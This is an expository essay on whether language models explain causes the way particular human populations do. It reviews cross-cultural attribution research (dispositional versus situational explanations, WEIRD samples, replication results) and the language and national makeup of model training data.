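# Which humans language model explanations resemble

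## What it means for an explanation to resemble a population's

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. People ask these chatbots to explain things, such as why a shop closed or why a friend has stopped calling. Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that habits of explanation differ, on average, between countries. The writing that models learn from comes much more from some countries than from others, so researchers have begun to ask whose habits the models pick up.

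When a student fails an exam, one neighbour might say that she is lazy or not very bright. Another might say that she had no time to study because her grandmother fell ill in the spring and the family counted on her to do the nursing. Her best friend might say it was bad luck, because the examiner happened to ask about the two chapters she had skipped. These explanations could all be true, but each person gives a different cause.

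In psychology, an attribution is a judgement about what caused a person's behaviour or an outcome. In a dispositional attribution, the cause is inside the person, such as character, ability or effort, while in a situational attribution it is outside the person, such as a role, a duty, circumstances or luck. Fritz Heider drew this distinction in 1958. Bernard Weiner later applied it to success and failure, with ability and effort as the inner causes and task difficulty and luck as the outer ones (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, *Talent or Luck?*, 2025).

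The two-way division is coarse because it groups the sick grandmother with the unlucky questions, although someone who accepts the grandmother as a reason might think bad luck a poor excuse. The contrast is clearer when a role is involved. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who helps a patient in trouble. An observer can explain this by what the nurse wants and believes, or by the fact that looking after patients is a nurse's job.

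WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, and describes the populations that psychologists have studied most. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), who introduced the label in *The Weirdest People in the World*, cite a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. They also argue that these subjects are often outliers, so findings about them are a poor guide to everyone else.

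The other pair is analytic and holistic thinking. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) describes analytic thinking as attending to an object apart from its surroundings, assigning it to a category and explaining its behaviour by the rules for that category. Holistic thinking attends to the context and explains events through the object's relationships with it. In the paper's historical example, Aristotle held that a stone falls because it has the property of gravity, while ancient Chinese thinkers looked for the causes of motion in a surrounding field of forces. "She failed because she is a weak student" resembles Aristotle's explanation because it attributes the event to a property of the person.

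There is some doubt about the theory as a general account of how nations think. In *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025) gave 993 university students three perceptual tasks and found differences between countries, but not the ones the theory predicts. Finding shapes inside other shapes is very different from explaining why someone failed an exam, so the result is stronger evidence against a single style in everything a population does than against differences in attribution.

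### How a model comes by its answers

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany, as if it were completing a quiz sheet. These later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and ratings of answers.

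Both pretraining and post-training could shape how a model explains things. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns to imitate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, a base model can produce explanations that call a student lazy, a granddaughter dutiful or a candidate unlucky, and the people who write the example answers and give the ratings influence which of these explanations a user sees.

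Researchers making a comparison also have to specify how they prompt the model. The default answer is what a model says when the prompt names no country, culture or persona. The prompt language is the language of the question. Someone in Cairo who asks in Arabic why students fail, and adds nothing else, gets a default answer with Arabic as the prompt language. A researcher who writes in English "answer as an Egyptian would" does not get a default answer, and the result may or may not be closer to what Egyptians say. The default answer deserves the most attention because people get it when they don't think to ask for anything different.

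### Ratings, reasons and values

A claim that a model explains like an American could be based on any of three measurements: how it rates a cause, what reasons it writes without being given a list, or how it answers questions about values.

For a rating, the researcher supplies the causes. Raj and colleagues offer a model four explanations of a failure (low effort, low ability, a difficult task, bad luck) and record the probability that it assigns to each. They then subtract the outer causes from the inner ones:

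$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

Suppose a model gives 0.40 to low effort, 0.15 to low ability, 0.35 to difficulty and 0.10 to bad luck. Then *d* is 0.55 minus 0.45, or 0.10, a slight lean towards the person on a scale from −1 to 1. This score is easy to compare across models and groups, but it omits causes that aren't on the list. A respondent who thinks the cause was a sick grandmother, for example, has to choose difficulty or luck, or else blame the student's effort, and the score doesn't show that the respondent had a different cause in mind.

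To study written reasons, the researcher asks why the student failed and sorts the answers. The model's output determines which causes appear, in what order and at what length, and whether the student's family is mentioned at all. This is slower, because someone has to read the answers and decide what counts as dispositional, but it is much closer to what a chatbot user sees.

The World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values and beliefs, includes questions such as how important family is in a person's life. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and compare its answers with those of people in different countries, but questions about values don't give respondents an event to explain.

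A person's values, or what he thinks is important, are different from his attributions, or why he thinks something happened. A father may hold that duty to one's elders comes before everything and still say that his daughter failed because she is idle. A model could therefore match the values common in his country without matching the attributions common there.

A model's ratings may not match its written reasons, even though both concern causes. A model could put most of its probability on low effort when given a list of causes, then answer an open question with three paragraphs about exam nerves, poor teaching and trouble at home. There is some evidence that writing reasons changes a rating. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models rate job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. When they told the models to give a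 rationale before the rating, the ratings shifted significantly on three of the six value dimensions. The models rated letters, not causes, so the result applies only loosely here, but it is a reason not to treat a rating given without a rationale as a summary of what the model would have written.

Even answers on values do not predict one another well. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions of cultural values, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did little better than chance, both with human scores and with scores from models told to answer for those countries. Agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups, as they added dimensions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because by then they were using most of the original six.

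Different measures of cultural thinking also hardly correlate across individual people. *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (2010) reports a large study with ten measures of how people see themselves in relation to others and ten measures of analytic and holistic thinking. The measures distinguished groups, but knowing how a person scored on one test of holistic thinking was almost no help in guessing their score on the next. It is unclear whether a language model is more like a group or an individual, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people but post-training has pushed it towards speaking as one character. If it behaves like an individual, a "Western" score on one test would be almost no help in predicting its scores on the others.

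### Nearest to a population, or within the human range

Suppose a study has chosen what to measure and has a number for the model and for each of several countries. "The model resembles country C" can mean that C is the nearest country in the comparison. It can also mean that the model falls within the range of human populations and is close enough to C that its number could plausibly have come from one of them. A model can meet the first, weaker condition without meeting the second. The invented figures below give the share of reasons for a failed exam that refer to something in the student.

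| | Dispositional reasons | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 35% | 55 points |
| Country B | 45% | 45 points |
| Country C | 60% | 30 points |
| Model | 90% | |

The model is nearest to C. But C is only 25 points from A, the country least like it, and 30 points from the model. On this measure, people in C explain failure more like people in A than like the model. A report that the model "explains like people in C" would correctly identify the nearest country but badly mislead readers about how similar the two are.

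One way to show this is to divide the average distance between the model and the countries by the average distance between countries. Here the ratio is 43.3 over 16.7, or 2.6. A ratio near 1 would mean that the model differs from the countries about as much as they differ from each other. Khan and colleagues computed such a ratio from survey answers on values for 15 countries, using models instructed to answer as people from those countries, and got 6.14 with one style of prompt and 1.94 with another. These ratios don't directly measure the models' default answers, but they show that the models' answers were well outside the human cluster even when the models were told to imitate people in it.

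A model can fall outside the human range on several measures taken together without being extreme on any one of them. The three countries might, for example, score 40, 50 and 60 on blaming effort and 60, 50 and 40 on blaming family circumstances, so that the more a country blames one, the less it blames the other. A model that scores 60 on both would be within the countries' range on each question but resemble none of them. A similar pattern may explain a result on values in *Which Humans?* by Atari, Xue and colleagues, which reports that a GPT model was an outlier among nations on two statistical combinations of survey answers, although its closest neighbours were WEIRD countries.

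A model can also lie well inside the human range without clearly resembling one country most. If the model in the table were at 52%, it would be 7 points from B and 8 from C. B would be the nearest country, but a slight rewording of the question could make it C without any change of interest. Which country is nearest, and whether it is close, also depend on which countries are compared. If the table included a country D at 88%, the original model at 90% would have a close neighbour. A comparison that leaves out most of Africa or the Pacific therefore cannot establish that a model is unlike all human populations, only that it is unlike the ones compared.

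### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

The figures for A, B and C were national averages, as they are in most of the data available to researchers. A culture is roughly what a group of people believes, values and does, and passes on to its children. A country can stand in for a culture only if people inside it are fairly alike and people in different countries are fairly different.

It is reasonable to expect people in the same country to share a culture, because schools, laws and broadcasters tend to stop at the border, and for most of history so did most people. But *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) points out that many borders never followed cultural lines. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies, largely for administrative convenience. The paper pooled 558 studies of work-related values and found that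 about 80% of the variation lay within countries and only about 20% between them.

If 80% of the variance is within countries, the standard deviation among people in a country is twice the standard deviation of country averages (the square root of 80/20). Suppose two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of country averages, and scores in each country follow a bell curve. A randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring country will then score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other country a little more than a third of the time. The 80% figure is for values at work, and attributions may cluster more or less tightly by country, but they very likely still overlap a great deal.

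The model in the table lies outside the averages of all three countries, but it may still resemble some of their residents. Country C, at 60%, surely has plenty of residents who would give dispositional reasons nine times out of ten, and A may have some as well. A model can therefore differ from every national average and still resemble a certain kind of person found in all the countries. Taras and colleagues suggest that occupation or social class may identify shared values better than nationality does. If so, a chatbot's account of the failed exam might be better compared with those of teachers, or of university graduates, in several countries. National figures remain the usual comparison because they already exist, though *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses them to adjust models, concedes that a country's average is a coarse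 target that can miss subcultures and individual variation.

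## Experiments on how people in different cultures explain

In 1967 the American psychologists Jones and Harris gave people an essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba and told some of them that the writer had had no choice about which side to argue. Even in this group, people who read a pro-Castro essay rated its writer as much more favourable to Castro than people who read an anti-Castro essay rated theirs. Psychologists use the term "correspondence bias" for inferring a trait or an attitude from behaviour that the situation would explain. The closely related "fundamental attribution error" is the general habit of explaining what people do by their character while neglecting their circumstances.

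Most of the people who had shown this habit were Americans, and in 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller tested whether it was really "fundamental". Macmillan's *Culture*, a textbook chapter, describes how she asked participants to explain some everyday actions. The Americans mostly named traits, such as recklessness or kindness. Hindus in India, explaining comparable behaviour, mostly named roles, obligations, the physical surroundings and other parts of the context.

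Miller also compared age groups. Macmillan's chart of her data, *Cultural difference in making attributions*, shows the share of attributions to the person among those to either the person or the situation. Americans had a higher share than Hindus, and the difference was greater among adults than among children.

This age trend suggests that people learn the habit as they grow up, because a bad translation of the questions or an inborn difference would probably have affected the children's answers as much as the adults'. But the adults and the children were different people, so a change between generations could have produced part of the trend.

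Children may learn more from what adults tell them than from what adults believe. Lillard, in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior* (1997), recounts Margaret Mead's work on the Manus of New Guinea. Manus adults were animists, who saw minds at work in things, but their children were not. Mead thought this was because the Manus language rarely makes an object the subject of an intentional verb, and because parents didn't give children animistic explanations. Lillard suggests that children consider a huge variety of explanations and keep the ones that people around them repeat. A language model has even less access to what people privately believe, since it learns only from what they have put into words.

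### Newspapers, fish and magnets

In 1991 Gang Lu, a graduate student from China, shot and killed several people at the University of Iowa. The psychologist Michael Morris read about the case in English-language campus papers, and his colleague Kaiping Peng told him that Chinese papers explained it differently. The Chinese papers wrote about Lu's bad relationship with his supervisor and how easily people can get guns in the United States. According to Lumen Learning, a publisher of online textbooks, Morris and Peng then compared reports of the killings in the *New York Times* and the *World Journal*, a Chinese-language newspaper.

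*Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) found more dispositional explanations in English-language newspapers and more situational ones in Chinese-language newspapers. Both covered the same crimes, so differences in the events can't explain this. In examples from *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* (Morris, Menon and Ames, 2001), an American report described a murderer as having "a short fuse", while a Chinese one detailed a murderer's isolation from his community. The Chinese-language *World Journal* is printed in the United States, so Chinese-language writing can show this pattern without coming from China.

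Newspaper reports of a murder may reflect house style, and a reporter who leads with the killer's temper may still think that the guns mattered. Morris and Peng therefore also asked survey respondents to weigh personal and situational causes of recent murders, and to judge whether different circumstances would have averted them. Chinese respondents differed from Americans on both. The judgments about averting the murders are a good check on the newspaper result because journalists' habits of phrasing don't affect them.

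Similarly, sports writers in Hong Kong explained results less by the players' dispositions than American sports writers did, but the gap was smaller in editorials. Editorial writers deal with more complicated questions and are accountable for what they say, so they probably put more effort into finding causes. Comparisons of explanations, including those written by models, therefore need to hold the genre constant.

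Morris and Peng also used cartoons of fish. If one fish swims ahead of a group, it may be leading the others or they may be chasing it. American students were more inclined to see the fish's movement as caused by something inside it, and Chinese students by something outside it. The cartoons didn't show a news event, so it is harder to argue that the students were just repeating what journalists in their country had said about one.

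Morris and Peng found no difference between the two countries when the students judged physical events. In later work, however, Chinese participants referred to the surrounding field more often than Americans did when explaining ambiguous events that involved floating, air currents or magnetism. The two groups gave almost identical explanations for levers and colliding balls.

Two accounts of what people learn fit these results. On the first, people in China learn to attend to context in general, and this affects how they explain fish, murders and magnets. If so, Chinese children shown a man, a woman and a child should group the woman with the child, because mothers look after babies, and they do (researchers have since given GPT models a similar task). On the second, which Morris and colleagues defend, people learn a narrower theory about which kinds of things act on their own. In America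 this theory is mainly about individuals, and in China it is more about groups, such as families and organisations.

The narrower account has the advantage of predicting patchy results. Psychologists in the 1980s tried to show that people have a general style, analytic or contextual, across all tasks, but individuals' scores on tasks with different kinds of material did not correlate. The large 2010 study described earlier had the same difficulty. The magnet results are harder for the narrower account to explain, though, because people don't think of a magnetic field as a person or a group. Both accounts may be partly right. The difference matters in practice for language models, whose answers about physics are some guide to their answers about people if the general account is correct, but not if the narrower one is.

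Morris and colleagues also conjecture, with illustrations, that these theories may spread mainly through texts, including advertisements and proverbs as well as the classics. They suggest that each text a person reads brings certain ideas to mind and shifts them slightly towards its own content. This is close to a literal description of how developers train a language model, where each document slightly adjusts the numbers that determine the next prediction.

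On this view, people in both countries know both kinds of theory, and culture affects which comes to mind more easily. Experiments support this. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* reports that Mainland Chinese students gave more external attributions after seeing images of Chinese culture and more internal ones after seeing images of American culture. The researchers also replicated a 25-year-old finding of the same kind with students in Hong Kong. If a few pictures can change a person's attributions, a single measurement shows which kind of explanation came to mind more easily at the time, but doesn't rule out that the person also uses the other.

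### East Asians infer traits too

Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) reviewed the evidence and argue that people infer dispositions in East Asia too, and in most other places. East Asians tend to think of dispositions as more changeable, but the difference in attribution comes mainly from their stronger belief in the power of the situation, and it shows most clearly when something draws attention to the situation. Some summaries of this work are less careful and suggest that the attribution error is peculiar to the West. The National Academies' *Cultural Variations in Cognition* lists the findings from India, China and Japan among the anomalies that led theorists to question whether a bounded, independent person is the natural unit of analysis.

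In an experiment, Choi and Nisbett told Korean and American participants about a seminary student, a very kind and religious person, who was late to deliver a sermon and came across a man in a doorway asking for help. In both countries, participants who did not know what happened next put the chance that the student would help at about 80%, so Koreans were just as willing as Americans to predict behaviour from character.

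Other participants learned that the student had walked past and were asked what chance of helping they would have given beforehand. Americans still said about 80% and were very surprised by the outcome, while Koreans said about 50% and were not. The Korean participants apparently explained the unkind act so quickly that it no longer seemed unlikely. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it is a drawback of being ready to see many causes.

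Choi and Nisbett also repeated the essay experiment with some participants first writing an essay themselves on a side they had not chosen. Doing this did not change how strongly Americans inferred the writer's attitude from the essay, but it made Koreans' inferences much weaker. Experiments with Japanese participants gave a similar result. A Korean who hasn't felt the constraint may therefore answer much as an American would, so a study that mentions the constraint only in passing could miss the difference between the cultures.

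Americans also explain behavior by context and Koreans also explain it by character, so it is wrong to say that Westerners use character and others use context. A more defensible claim is that East Asians, on average, give more weight than Americans to a constraint they have noticed. This claim is limited to East Asia because Choi and colleagues used evidence from there to separate the two habits. The Hindus in Miller's study may have differed from Americans for another reason, such as a stronger sense of obligation.

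The contrast between individual character and circumstances leaves out explanations that cite a group's dispositions. When East Asians explain a scandal in an organisation by dispositions, they cite the group's dispositions more often than Americans do. Morris and colleagues describe a related survey in which Singaporean students were less likely than Americans to agree that individuals have free will and follow their own internal direction, and more likely to agree with parallel statements about organisations. "The firm is greedy" is a dispositional explanation of the firm's behaviour but a situational explanation of the behaviour of the clerk who falsified the accounts, so two people sorting written explanations could easily classify it differently.

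### How many causes, and whose thoughts

People in different cultures also differ in how much information they consider relevant before they explain something. In a 2003 study, Incheol Choi and others gave Koreans, Asian Americans and European Americans a detective story and a long list of facts, and asked which facts were irrelevant to solving the mystery. Koreans ruled out far fewer facts than European Americans did, and Asian Americans came in between, which fits the idea that people learn the habit from those around them. In a related study, Koreans expected an event to have wider effects than Americans did.

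A person could therefore give the same share of dispositional reasons as an American while considering twice as many reasons. The inner-minus-outer score from the previous section would not show this difference.

The preferred form of an explanation also varies across cultures. In 2014 Gary Klein and others compared preferences for simple and complex explanations in Malaysia and the United States. Peters and Carman, who use such findings to criticise explainable AI, summarise the result as a preference for more detailed explanations among the East Asian participants. This is consistent with the detective study, since people who think more facts matter should want explanations that include more of them. But people who prefer to read detailed explanations may still give short ones.

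Cultures differ on whether one should describe another person's thoughts at all. In *Cultural and Linguistic Anthropology and the Opacity of Other Minds* (2008), the anthropologists Robbins and Rumsey discuss societies in parts of the Pacific where people say, or imply by how they behave, that nobody can know what is in someone else's mind. They call this the doctrine of the opacity of other minds. According to Peters and Carman, people in these societies are expected not to speculate, at least publicly, about what others are thinking.

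The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes opacity as the understanding that one cannot know another's mind, or that one should not presume to know it. These have different consequences, and the words "at least publicly" are important because someone who thinks it rude to discuss a neighbour's motives may still have firm private opinions about them. *The Anthropology of Intentions* describes the doctrine as a hypothesis that Robbins and Rumsey drew from existing ethnographic accounts, so the evidence comes from observers living among people rather than from controlled comparisons.

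Whichever interpretation is right, the habit affects what people say. If someone in Chicago asks why a friend has stopped calling, "she is angry with you" is a normal answer. In a community that follows the doctrine, that answer could be bad manners, and a better one might describe what the friend has been doing lately or suggest asking her. A count of dispositional and situational reasons might give the same figure for both communities, even though one of them avoids mentioning mental states.

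### What happened when others repeated the studies

The largest test of this literature was *Many Labs 2* (2018), by Richard Klein and colleagues. Laboratories in 36 countries repeated 28 findings with about 15,000 participants, and about half of the 28 showed a significant effect in the original direction. One of the repeated studies was a 2002 experiment on correspondence bias by Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama. They gave 58 American and 49 Japanese undergraduates an essay about the death penalty and told them that the writer had not chosen which side to argue. The students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 1 (against the death penalty) to 15 (in favour).

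| | Writer assigned to argue in favour | Writer assigned to argue against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students, 2002 | 10.82 | 3.30 | 7.52 |
| Japanese students, 2002 | 9.27 | 7.02 | 2.25 |
| *Many Labs 2*, all countries | 10.98 | 4.45 | 6.53 |

A reader who ignored the essay's content because the writer had no choice would produce a gap of zero. The American gap was 2.47 standard deviations of people's answers, the Japanese gap 0.74 and the pooled gap 1.82. The margin of error for the Japanese gap is wide, from slightly below zero to 1.59, and slightly overlaps the American one. The original difference between the countries was large, but the samples were too small to measure it well.

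The bias clearly replicated, with 7,197 participants, but that doesn't settle whether it is stronger in America than in Japan. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the 2002 study as successfully replicated. The result it cites is the pooled bias, which doesn't confirm the cultural difference.

The pooled gap gives a hint about the rest of the world. About 39% of all the project's participants were in the United States. If that share also held for the essay task, and the Americans had a gap of 7.52 as in 2002 while everyone else had the Japanese gap of 2.25, the pooled gap would have been about 4.3. It was actually 6.53, which would put the average gap outside the United States at about 5.9. This calculation is rough, and many of the participants outside the United States were in other Western countries. But it supports Choi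 and colleagues' view that people in many places infer attitudes from behaviour, and it suggests that Japanese students in 2002 are a poor stand-in for non-Americans in general.

Participants who found the essay more persuasive also showed a larger bias. This seems partly reasonable, because arguing well for a view one does not hold takes some sympathy or skill, so a good essay may be weak evidence that the writer believes it.

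Another of the 28 studies concerned India. In 2010 Krishna Savani and others reported that Indians regarded 61% of their personal actions as choices, compared with 71% of their actions towards other people, while for Americans the figures were 83% and 82%. When Klein and colleagues repeated the study with 122 participants in Indian university laboratories, both figures were 63%, so the difference between the two kinds of action did not replicate. The Indian participants, though a small sample, still described fewer of their actions as choices than the project's full university sample, where the figures were 74% for personal actions and 82% for interpersonal ones.

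Across all 28 findings, it made little difference whether a sample came from a WEIRD country. A later reanalysis with other measures of culture found slightly larger effects of culture but reached much the same conclusion. This is weak evidence against the attribution findings, because most of the 28 had nothing to do with attribution and there was no strong reason to expect some of them to vary by culture.

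The samples also weakened the test, because most participants came from university subject pools or from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. People with more formal education tend to be culturally closer to Americans, so students in Delhi or Santiago may resemble students in Ohio more than their grandparents do. Miyamoto and Kitayama published a reply, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Many Labs 2 Project* lists as *Cultural Differences in Correspondence Bias Are Systematic and Multifaceted*.

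The original studies also relied on narrow samples. Most participants in the research on East Asian and Western thinking were students, and most of the Western participants were Americans, who may differ more from East Asians than Europeans or Latin Americans do. Findings about Korean and American undergraduates are useful, but they are weak evidence about Korean farmers and even weaker evidence about people in Portugal.

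### Africa, Latin America and the Arab world

Outside North America and Asia, experiments on attribution are scarce. Bender and Beller, in *Culture and Causal Cognition*, complain that researchers have addressed culture's role in how people think about causes "astonishingly rarely". Peters and Carman cite a 1993 study by Al-Zahrani and Kaplowitz as evidence that people in Saudi Arabia prefer external explanations. They also cite work in which Mexicans, along with several Asian groups, more strongly endorsed the idea that roles and duties describe a person better than traits do. Both results are consistent with the Indian and Chinese ones. But one Saudi study is weak evidence about other Arab countries, such as Morocco and Oman, and the Mexican result comes from ratings of agreement rather than from explanations people wrote.

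Much of the material on Africa is ethnographic. Lillard describes the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard lived among in the 1920s. The Azande used witchcraft to explain some behaviour that Americans would attribute to the person who did it. When they thought a question was important enough, they consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it lived. This evidence is a century old and covers one ethnic group on a continent of well over a billion people.

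It does, however, expose a limit of the usual categories. A witch is outside the person whose behaviour needs explaining, so a researcher would have to classify witchcraft as "situational", like bad weather or a difficult exam. But a witch has intentions, so an explanation by witchcraft is in some ways closer to blaming a malicious colleague. Lillard distinguishes seven kinds of explanation for why a woman is jiggling her leg: her nervous temperament, her belief that jiggling will help her lose weight, the speech she is about to give, her mother-in-law making her nervous, a god or an ancestor, three cups of coffee, and the position of the planets. Nearly all the experiments compare only two of these kinds, those illustrated by her temperament and the speech.

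People in large societies also explain events by God and fate. *Deity and Destiny* compared Christians and Hindus and found that fatalistic Christians mostly saw a deity at work in their own lives, while Hindus emphasised destiny as much as a deity. When explaining someone else's misfortune, Christians favoured fate over chance only if they knew of some misdeed, whereas knowing of one made no difference to Hindus. Destiny would have to be classed as luck, almost its opposite, on Raj and colleagues' list of four causes.

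In tests of simple logic among the Kpelle and Vai of West Africa and among villagers in Yucatán, Western-style schooling was the best predictor of success, and two or three years of it were enough to make a difference. These tests did not measure attribution, but if schooling also affects how people explain, some apparent differences between national cultures could be differences in education, which experiments on university students would tend to hide.

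### Predictions for a model that explains as Americans do

If a model explains as Americans do, it should infer people's attitudes from essays they were made to write. On the death-penalty task, the gap should be around 7.5 points. The pooled international sample had a gap of 6.5, so a result in this range would be weak evidence of a specifically American pattern. A gap near 2 would be more informative, because it would be evidence against an American pattern.

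Changing the situation and checking whether the answer changes is probably more useful. The prompt could first describe in detail the writer's experience of being assigned a side, with no choice. A model that explains as Americans do should judge the writer's attitude much as before, while one that explains as Koreans do should infer less about it. Both models should predict that the kind seminary student will help, but their answers should differ after each is told that he walked past. The American-like model should still answer that it would have expected him to help and that his failure to do so is surprising.

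In the detective story, the model should treat many facts as irrelevant. In explaining a company scandal, it should cite the character of individual managers more readily than that of the company. It should say what an absent friend is thinking when asked. It should not differ from Chinese participants on levers and colliding balls, where the human groups agreed. If it does, culture is unlikely to be the reason.

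The preference for simpler explanations is harder to test. A chatbot could learn in post-training to give long answers with many factors because raters like them. Its answers would then look more Korean than American in this respect, for a reason unrelated to Korean culture. A researcher could ask for exactly three causes and look at which ones the model gives, but this would not show how many it would have given otherwise.

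The scenarios also need to be new. Miller's study, the Castro essay and the Iowa shooting are all in textbooks, and models have very likely learned from those textbooks or summaries of them. A model that recognises the essay task may give the answer a psychology lecturer would mark correct. Its explanations would then look less American than the ones it gives when a user asks why a colleague was rude in a meeting.

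The experiments with pictures suggest that which humans a model's explanations resemble may depend on the prompt language. A model trained on both English and Chinese newspapers could shift as the bicultural students did, giving more dispositional reasons when asked in English and more situational ones when asked in Chinese. A researcher who tested such a model only in English would see the American pattern and miss the different one in Chinese.

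## Whose writing and whose ratings go into a model

Few models learn from English and Chinese in similar amounts. Developers take most of their training text from the web, discard much of it, and then train the model further on example answers and ratings. Each step can change whose explanations the model learns.

### Who writes the pages

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used software to analyse the pages where the creators of 10.3 million English-language websites describe themselves. The pages date from 2020 to 2023, so the figures are historical. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Most of the sites that the software could match to a country were American or British, followed by Indian, Canadian and Australian sites. Among individuals, the most common occupations were in the arts, design and media. Each website counts once, regardless of how many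 words it contains or how many people contribute to it.

Some of the English text comes from governments outside the West. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracts 118 million state media articles from two large public collections of training text, FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (many languages). A reporter who writes in English for an African or Asian state newspaper may well explain a crime differently from a reporter in Ohio. But even at a generous 1,000 tokens (word pieces) each, the articles would equal less than 1% of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb alone.

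### How much of it is in English

Estimates of each language's share of the web differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites whose language is known. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which counts pages, puts English at about 20% and Chinese at about 19%.

For language models, the archive developers use matters more than either count. Common Crawl is an organisation that copies web pages into a public archive. It lists Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb among the many training collections others have made from the archive, and acknowledges that the archive has too much English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the archive's pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column divides the share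 of pages by the share of speakers.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

If OBDILCI is right, people write far more Chinese than the archive collects. It also estimates that Chinese makes up under 3% of pages on the million most visited sites, so a crawler that mostly visits popular sites would miss a lot of Chinese writing.

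A model's training text usually has an even higher share of English than the archive, though few developers publish the language mix. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having base models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each passage. They assumed that the mix of languages in this output reflects the mix in the training text. For Llama 2, whose developer published the shares, the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of about 0.8). This checks only the order, not the percentages, so the figures below are approximate.

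| | English | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43% | Russian, 10% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92% | Chinese, 3% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 75% | Spanish, 6% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73% | Chinese, 23% |
| Sarashina2.2 (Japan) | 74% | Japanese, 21% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63% | Japanese, 36% |

Even the Chinese and Japanese developers appear to have used more English than any other language. The published figure for Llama 2, 89.7% English, is from 2023, and Llama 3.1 and LLM-jp-3 date from 2024. *Apertus* (2025) describes a newer model trained on 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the training text in languages other than English.

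Training on more text in a language makes a model better at that language. *M-GATE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of a model's translations into a language and the logarithm of that language's share of Common Crawl, across 29 languages. Takase and Honda found that scores on quizzes about Japanese culture correlated with the computation spent on Japanese text rather than with total training computation. Neither result is about explanations. A model could know many facts about Japanese culture and still explain a student's behavior by calling her lazy, where a Japanese teacher would mention her family.

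### English-speaking, Western, educated, online

The share of English in a model's training text is an imperfect measure of how Western that text is, although researchers often use it as one. It counts a column in a Lagos newspaper as Western and leaves out a German gardening forum. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) instead scores countries separately on each part of the acronym, using, for example, average years of schooling for "educated" and a classification of civilisations for "Western". Japan scores highly overall but does not count as Western.

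Japanese also has the highest ratio in the table of pages and speakers, while the ratio for Spanish is below 1, although Spain is as Western as Germany. The archive therefore seems skewed towards rich countries with many people online at least as much as towards the West. This matters for attribution because the experiments on East Asians would predict that more Japanese text pulls a model towards situational explanations, while more German text probably does not.

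Education and internet use also vary within a country. People who publish online are probably not a random sample of its population, and those who never go online contribute almost nothing unless someone else puts their words online.

American usage dominates the English in pretraining text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six collections of that text. American spellings made up between 73% and 87% of the spelling pairs, and American words between 61% and 75% of the vocabulary pairs. The British forms include the work of writers outside Britain, since schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions. This is decent evidence that Americans wrote most of the English, although many people in other countries, such as South Korea and Brazil, also use American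 spellings.

### What the filters keep

Much of the web is spam, menus and product listings, so developers filter it. They often train a classifier on text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users link to, and drop pages that don't resemble it. Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on the websites they studied. When set to keep only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, three of the classifiers kept between 27% and 32% of the pages from news and media sites. One of these three, trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, also put 21% of personal blogs in the bottom tenth.

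Filters meant to keep only English text can also remove English written in particular places. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because the East Asian pages often include some Chinese or unfamiliar names. Explanations that East Asians write in English, which might have made the English text less American, are therefore more likely to be removed.

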